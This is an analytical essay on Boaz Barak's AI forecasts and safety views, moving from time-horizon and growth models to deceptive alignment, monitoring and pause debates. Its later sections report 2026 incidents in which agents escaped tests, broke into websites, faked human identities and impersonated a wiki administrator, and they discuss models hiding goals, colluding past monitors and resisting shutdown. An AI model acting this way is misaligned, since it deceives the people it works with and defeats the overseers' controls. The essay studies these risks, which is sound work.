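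The time-horizon scale is somewhat uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but was close to Barak's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was in that flat stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two years later, was beyond it, so the growth in horizon exaggerates the progress between them, but not the progress since.

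A task's length also leaves out much of what makes it hard. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A chess player facing equally rated opponents would instead expect to win some games and lose some against each of them.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* takes this objection further. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. A reply in the comments is that the trend is an empirical regularity, like a scaling law, and can predict well without a theory behind it. METR's *Research* page reports that horizons grew at generally similar rates across nine benchmarks, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, which gives the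 reply some support. The reply is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't justify Barak's next step, which treats length as the only thing that decides whether AI can do a task.

### From longer tasks to fewer human tasks

Barak assumes that in some industry, the share of tasks that take a person at least T falls in proportion to 1/T. If AI can do everything shorter than its horizon h, the share left for people is proportional to 1/h. (The post says the horizon is "proportional" to the unautomated share, where it must mean inversely proportional.) Each doubling of the horizon then halves what is left:

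1/2 → 1/4 → 1/8 → 1/16 → 1/32

If the task horizon T doubles every six months, the 1/T rule takes an industry from half automated to 97% automated in two years. Barak calls this rule "not really justified", and the result depends heavily on it. If the unautomated share instead falls as 1/√T, the horizon has to quadruple to halve that share, and the same change takes four years.

A less obvious problem is that Barak counts tasks, while employers pay for hours. Under his rule, there are half as many tasks of two to four minutes as of one to two minutes, but each takes twice as long, so every doubling of the horizon automates the same number of working hours. If tasks range from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours, the range contains about 17 doublings, each covering about 6% of the hours. The four doublings that raise the automated share of tasks from half to 97% would cover only 24%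 of the hours. Automation would take over a steady 12% or so of total hours each year. That is faster than automation over the past 80 years, but it matches the steady trend Barak takes from charts by Chad Jones and Tonetti. Human work would decline exponentially only if the 1/T rule held for hours.

Very long tasks may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Cotra thinks most software projects that take many months are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks at most. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then complete projects of any size by dividing them up. She expects this to work for many projects but probably not completely, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

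Barak admits that his calculation ignores diffusion, the lag between what AI can do and what firms use it for, and this omission already matters. At the 3.6-month doubling, an industry that was half automated when he published would be about 95% automated by December 2026. Programming is the most likely candidate, but most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human in October.

### From automation to growth

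US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the spread of electricity, cars and computers. Computing improved by some 40% a year under Moore's law without changing that growth rate. One explanation is that people remained the bottleneck. All of Barak's growth estimates depend on how far AI can remove that bottleneck.

In the simplest estimate, if AI fully automates a share x of the economy and everything else stays the same, GDP rises by at most a factor of 1/(1 - x). Automating software, at 2% of the economy, would add about 2% to GDP. Automating all cognitive labour, which Barak puts at 30% or more, would raise GDP by a factor of 1/0.7, a gain of about 43%. Spread over a decade, that adds 3.6% a year. This is a huge effect, but doubling GDP in ten years takes total growth of about 7% a year. To reach that, AI would also have to make the rest of the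 economy more productive, for example through new inventions.

Barak then treats AI as extra workers. He uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula in which output is proportional to K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour. With capital fixed, adding 10 million AI workers to the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would multiply output by (170/160)^0.6, an increase of about 4%. Adding 50 million would raise output by 18%, and doubling the workforce would raise it by about 50%.

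How soon AI reaches such numbers depends on price. Barak notes that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has fallen tenfold or more a year, so a job that AI can do may cost almost nothing a year later. If AI adds 100,000 workers in the first year and the yearly addition then grows tenfold each year, AI workers outnumber human ones after four years. In Barak's more cautious case, where the addition only doubles each year, this takes ten years. The tenfold rate probably overstates the supply, since a lower price does not produce more chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a year.

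The Cobb-Douglas sum also treats an AI worker as a full substitute for a person. Barak drops that assumption in his last model, a simplified version of one by the economist Benjamin Jones. People still do a share ρ of the tasks, and AI does the rest λ times as productively. Productivity then becomes

1/(ρ + (1 - ρ)/λ)

The productivity gain can never exceed 1/ρ. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, even free and instant AI makes them at most ten times as productive. Further price drops therefore soon add little. With ρ at 1/4, raising λ from 10 to 100 lifts productivity only from 3.1 to 3.9.

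Barak wants to know when productivity will have risen tenfold, roughly the scale of the industrial revolution. For this he uses a different condition, which he believes follows from Jones's assumptions:

9/[(2 - ρ)/√λ + 2ρ]^2 ≥ 10

In his fast scenario, ρ shrinks fourfold and λ grows tenfold each year. After one year, ρ is 1/4 and λ is 10. He calls this almost transformative, which is fair because the left side is 8.1 and reaches 10 about a month later. He finds the fourfold rate arguably unrealistic and suggests that 1.1-fold, or 9% of the remaining tasks a year, may be more reasonable. Even with unlimited λ, ρ must fall below 0.47, which takes about eight years at that rate.

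The two formulas give very different waiting times, however:

| Yearly fall in ρ | Yearly rise in λ | Years to tenfold, Barak's condition | Years to tenfold, simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 10-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 10-fold | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 1.1-fold | 10-fold | 7.8 | 24 |
| 1.1-fold | 2-fold | 8.7 | 24 |

The square in Barak's condition makes productivity respond much more strongly as ρ falls. At the slow rate, his conclusion that transformative growth could come within one or two decades holds only if that condition is right. Both formulas support his other conclusion, that the speed of automation matters far more than the fall in costs. The count of years also starts late, because Jones assumes half of all tasks are already automated. Barak's example is research and development, where a tenfold gain would reach GDP only as firms use the results.

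### If AI speeds up AI research

All these calculations keep the doubling time fixed until AI can automate its own development. Barak leaves open whether that would produce a singularity, a steeper slope, a single jump or just enough progress to maintain the old trend. In July 2026 two METR researchers and seven other economists published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of simple models of this feedback. According to METR's summary, the outcome depends on how strongly better models speed up the next improvement, and their effect on algorithmic progress is the least certain part. Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could stop an acceleration, but the economists do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they describe their parameter estimates as a very loose first draft.

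Moderate feedback would hardly change Barak's two-year step, but it would greatly change the longer forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. His four doublings would then take about 21 months instead of 24. But any number of doublings would fit within five years. Growth without limit is impossible in practice, so some bottleneck would have to stop it.

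### Forecasts and the economy of 2026

Barak compares his scenario with two published forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual GDP growth, and Goldman Sachs expects it to add about 1.5. Doubling GDP in a decade would require adding about 5 points. Over ten years, these increases would make the economy 1%, 16% and 63% larger, respectively, than it would otherwise have been.

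Evidence from individual workers is mixed. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gain, and the trial tested much older tools.

National figures do not yet show which forecast is closest. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Investment in AI was one reason for the upward revision. But a new data centre adds to GDP when it is built, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. Output per hour is closer to what Barak's models describe. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*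 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that it grew 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. That is too low for AI to be contributing 5%, but it doesn't show whether Acemoglu's forecast or Goldman's is closer, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. It also can't be used to test Barak's main estimate, which begins only once AI is already adding noticeably to growth.

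## How the estimates shaped his view of risk, up to the 2026 graphs

Barak also used his estimates to argue about the risks of AI. In 2022 and 2023 he drew three largely reassuring conclusions: that AI is too expensive to get out of control suddenly, that extra intelligence is of limited use in long-term planning, and that only a small part of a model needs aligning. By March 2026, when he summed up the state of AI safety in four graphs, he was less reassured and relied on different evidence.

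### Too expensive to run amok

The 2022 cost estimate ends with an addendum on existential risk. Boaz Barak argues there that because scaling up is so costly, AI will not go from booking restaurant tables one day to secretly equipping a world-destroying nanotechnology laboratory the next. Even if a model could train itself, the computation would still cost money. He therefore did not see a runaway AGI as a short-term existential risk, and he worried more about discrimination, weapons, surveillance and manipulation.

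The costs suggest that capability will rise in steps people can see coming, but not that the steps will stop short of danger. The argument also depends on the price of each step, which better methods soon reduced.

For safety, Barak preferred "trust, but verify" to making AI systems inherently good. He was encouraged by a finding in complexity theory that a weak computer can check a stronger one's work. For example, finding the prime factors of a huge number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy.

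A commenter on the blog replied that this suits a system that gives people answers to check, but companies have an incentive to build systems that act on their own. Whatever its goal, such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve that goal afterwards. The commenter compared Barak's approach to neglecting the design of a nuclear reactor because a concrete dome will surround it.

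Barak answered that the phrase came from dealings between Americans and Russians, who hardly trusted each other. He said that employers don't rely on the goodness of call-centre staff either, and that none of those workers has the nuclear launch codes. He added that engineers have long built systems from parts they don't trust, but nobody has experience of programming morals into a system.

His answer is stronger on limiting an AI's access than on checking its work. Checking is easy when someone can say exactly what counts as a correct answer, as with prime factors, but nobody can do that for a business plan or a piece of advice. Limits on access also have to withstand an AI that may be good at breaking into computers.

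### Diminishing returns to strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (November 2022), Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields. They argue that humanity would lose control only if some powerful AI had long-term goals and, in several key fields, only AIs with such goals were powerful. Otherwise people could defend themselves with short-term AI, which produces things that others can judge on delivery, such as a program or a bridge design.

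They doubt the second condition mainly because the world is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely extends a forecast by less than a week, however good the forecast already was. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb. AI would therefore be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

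As evidence, they cite the Swedish army's cognitive tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 on average, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored 7.4 but earned a third as much. But chief executives' average score rises with company size, from 5.8 at the smallest firms listed, so intelligence may help leaders.

Readers on the forums where the essay also appeared objected that wealth and technology keep growing over long periods, so a planner can aim to accumulate them without predicting the details. Barak replied that simple rules usually capture whatever is predictable in the long run. But when two rivals know the same rule, one can still apply it better. Another reader said that even a small advantage might make almost everyone switch to long-term AI.

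In *The shape of AGI* the next year, Barak inferred that leadership jobs would stay human. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that the industry has instead largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governing bodies. Ball opposes that future, and the industry's expectation is weak evidence about whether humans or AI would lead better.

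The most serious objection concerned deceptive alignment. If a model happens to acquire a long-term goal during training, it can best keep training from changing that goal by behaving well. Many different long-term goals would therefore produce good behaviour in training, and behavioural tests would not reveal them. The reader who raised this objection put the chance of a serious problem that arrives soon and resists simple fixes at about 25%. Edelman replied that the second condition holds only if such deception arises extremely consistently. That answers the objection to the argument as they stated it, but occasional deception would still be dangerous if developers could not tell which models were deceptive.

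The essay also reuses the cost argument to claim that if capability comes mainly from computing power, an AI cannot improve itself very far by rewriting its own code. Later developments have undercut this claim. By Kaplan's account, better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and AI now helps to find them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which could be imminent. Experiments still need chips, so self-improvement may have a limit, but it is further away than the essay suggested.

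### A forklift and its driver

In June 2023 Barak proposed that training compute is the unit of intelligence among models of the same general design, much as a local currency is the unit of wealth. Nearly all of that compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. He counted a trillion or more training steps in pretraining (apparently one for each predicted token) and fewer than a million in the fine-tuning that makes the model a useful assistant. Pretraining therefore accounts for about 99.9999% of the steps, though he claimed only that it was more than 99.9%.

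Barak argued that a pretrained model has no goals of its own, although it can play a character who has some. He called it an "intelligence forklift" because it supplies strength but needs a driver. In his view, only the driver, the small fine-tuned part, has to be aligned. He thought a malicious driver would have no automatic advantage, since everyone else could use the same forklift. He conceded that a forklift moving at 1,000 miles an hour could kill people by accident.

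Reinforcement learning has since become much more important. OpenAI's o1 far outperformed GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, so a training stage's share of compute is a poor guide to how much it adds to a model's ability. Reinforcement learning also trains models to pursue outcomes, which can lead them to cheat when cheating earns the reward.

The forklift may also have goals. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. That could make alignment easier, because a model that has learned human values from text needs less teaching. But it also means developers cannot focus only on the last stage of training.

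Barak's later work keeps one part of the idea. If the same pretrained model can have different drivers, a developer can use one copy as a worker and another as its inspector. This is useful only if the inspector follows its own instructions.

By 2025 Barak had moved from containing AI towards aligning it, although he still did not want to rely on its morals. In *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he argues that safety will not be solved on its own and that alignment should focus on compliance rather than human values. In July 2025 he recommended that post and "Machines of Faithful Obedience" to prospective students in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025).

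### Four graphs without data

Barak published *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* in March 2026. He drew the graphs from intuition, so readers can dispute only their shapes.

The first graph shows capability rising exponentially. Barak cites METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, and thinks the curve may have recently begun to bend upward as AI speeds up AI development.

The second graph has one line for how aligned models are and a steeper one for how aligned they need to be. More capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving. Models are still dishonest at times, exploit loopholes in their rewards and are vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Barak also wants alignment researchers to study large numbers of agents working together,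 as well as single conversations. He expects progress to come from many rounds of experiments rather than one missing idea. AI can help with those experiments, but developers can't wait for it to solve the problem, because companies are already using it for riskier work.

The third graph shows little sign of scheming, by which he means a model covertly pursuing its own long-term goals. He calls this perhaps the most important good news so far. People can no longer reliably supervise everything models do, but models can supervise one another as long as they do not collude.

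In the fourth graph, society's readiness hardly improves while the need for it grows. Barak sees governments failing to prepare for biological and cyber threats, economic disruption and state abuse of AI. He considers this perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he thinks a pause is neither feasible nor practical, and he doubts that governments would use the time well.

### The missing scale

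When Barak posted the graphs on the forum LessWrong, one reader noticed that the horizontal axes showed capability on a logarithmic scale, but the vertical axes had no stated scale. If the alignment axis is linear, multiplying capability by a given factor adds only a fixed amount of alignment. If it is logarithmic, the gap between the two lines is much larger than it looks.

Barak said he had been deliberately vague but that some kind of logarithmic axis made sense. When capability grows tenfold, the probability of error should fall by some factor C. Suppose C has to be 10 but developers achieve only 5. After three tenfold increases in capability, errors are 8 times too common, and after six they are 64 times too common. On a logarithmic axis, this growing gap appears as two straight lines that slowly diverge.

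Time horizons give a rough idea of how large C must be. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the tasks models can complete become about ten times longer in a year. If longer tasks take proportionally more steps, and each step carries the same small risk of misbehaviour, a model will misbehave about ten times as often per task. Developers would have to cut the risk per step tenfold every year to keep the risk per task constant, even before allowing for higher stakes.

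The reader also pointed out that the fourth graph did not seem to use a logarithmic scale. Plotted on the same scale as that graph, alignment might look as bad as society's readiness.

### Looking aligned and being aligned

Other readers thought the graphs confused detected misalignment with actual misalignment. One compared this to a chemist in the 1600s who puts a scrap of iron on a balance, sees it read zero, and concludes that iron atoms weigh almost nothing. Barak replied that people see better alignment when they use the models as well as in tests. But ordinary use can miss hidden goals too. Companies also train away the misbehaviour they find, so a model would come to look aligned even if it wasn't.

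Another reader asked why people who warn about AI cite the misbehaviour that tests uncover if tests are so unreliable. The answer was that a positive result is more informative than a negative one. For example, a positive flu test almost certainly means you have flu, but a negative one does not mean you are healthy.

In response, Barak drew four more graphs:

- A: alignment keeps improving, and the gap between observed and actual alignment stays limited.
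- B: he says little about this one, but alignment seems to get worse in a way that developers can see.
- C: models develop long-term goals as they become more capable, and by then can hide them.
- D: models already have such goals and hide them, so people find out too late.

He thought A was the most likely but said developers must keep watching for B. The absence of visible scheming doesn't distinguish A from C, because current models would show none under C either. To show how a long flat line could mislead, one reader treated scheming as the product of four things: a misaligned goal, resistance to correction, the ability to evade safeguards, and an understanding of the situation. If three of these rise from 10% to 90% while the fourth stays at 0.01%, scheming becomes 729 times more common but still occurs less than once in 10,000 cases. Barak was not sure he accepted this breakdown.

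### Bounded misalignment

Barak developed his case for A in July, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He calls the failures of current models "bounded misalignment". A model given task X may exploit a loophole in X or break rules to finish it, but it does not pretend to do X while secretly working on an unrelated goal Z. As evidence that inability is not the only reason models don't do this, he cites the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. Even the summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long, so the model could clearly plan ahead. This weakens scenario C somewhat, but planning a proof is different from planning to deceive, and the proof is not evidence against D.

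If misalignment is bounded, extra monitors help. When three monitors each independently miss a fifth of bad actions, only 0.8% of those actions get past all three. But if the monitors collude, using a hundred is no better than using one.

Barak also expects that when AI builds its successors, misalignment will either grow or shrink with each generation, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly constant. A 10% reduction per generation would leave 12% of the original misalignment after 20 generations, while a 10% increase would multiply it nearly sevenfold. But misalignment could also settle at a steady level without any coincidence, if each generation removes a tenth of the old faults and adds a fixed number of new ones. That level could still be too high. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink through investment and good execution, without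 new discoveries, but says this remains to be seen.

### The incidents of 2026

Models can do real harm even if their misalignment is bounded. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions, including breaking into websites.

At least two of the escapes involved deception. Agents in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute invented human identities to manipulate people. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. Some posed as its administrator, using the same username with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. They were working on the tasks they had been given, so this was not scheming in Barak's sense, but the wiki case shows that agents can cooperate in unauthorised ways without sharing a secret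 long-term goal. The escapes also count against his 2022 confidence in guardrails, because the guardrails failed in tests that specialists had set up.

The wiki case also weakens the assumption that monitors fail independently. Agents that cooperate without permission might also cover for one another, although a monitor with separate instructions may be less likely to do so. This supports Barak's call in March for research on large numbers of agents working together.

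Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training models on human feedback, is more worried than Barak. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he sees a meaningful risk that rapid self-improvement will very soon lead to an irreversible loss of control, and does not think the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), he later put the chance of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. Barak thinks things will more likely than not go well, which is compatible with a 10% risk. They differ more over how hard the remaining work is than over the odds.

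### A softer view of a pause

By July Barak no longer dismissed a pause. He wrote that a verified pause should certainly be among the options, and that the best reason for one would be to let safety research catch up. His remaining doubts were mostly practical. Inspectors would struggle to tell alignment research from capability research, and a developer might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. If a pause covered only new models, companies might race even harder to sell existing ones. A pause could also protect the leading companies from competition, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the states that already had the bomb.

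He also worries about how restrictions could affect who holds power. If AGI goes badly, he expects a "hot mess" of several failures rather than a single catastrophe. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack makes the US government withdraw new models from general use, and the strongest systems remain only in laboratories and the military. China then starts a secret programme of its own, and one side eventually strikes first. Barak therefore wants to keep releasing advanced models widely, with strong monitoring, and to give courts, legislators and the press access to them.

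Governments have become somewhat more active since he drew the fourth graph. In November, Way Into AI reported that California was suing OpenAI and had proposed a power to shut down AI systems. Anthropic has also postponed its next training run, which shows that a company can delay its own work voluntarily. Barak's doubts about verification apply to a harder case, in which rival companies and countries all have to stop and prove to one another that they have.
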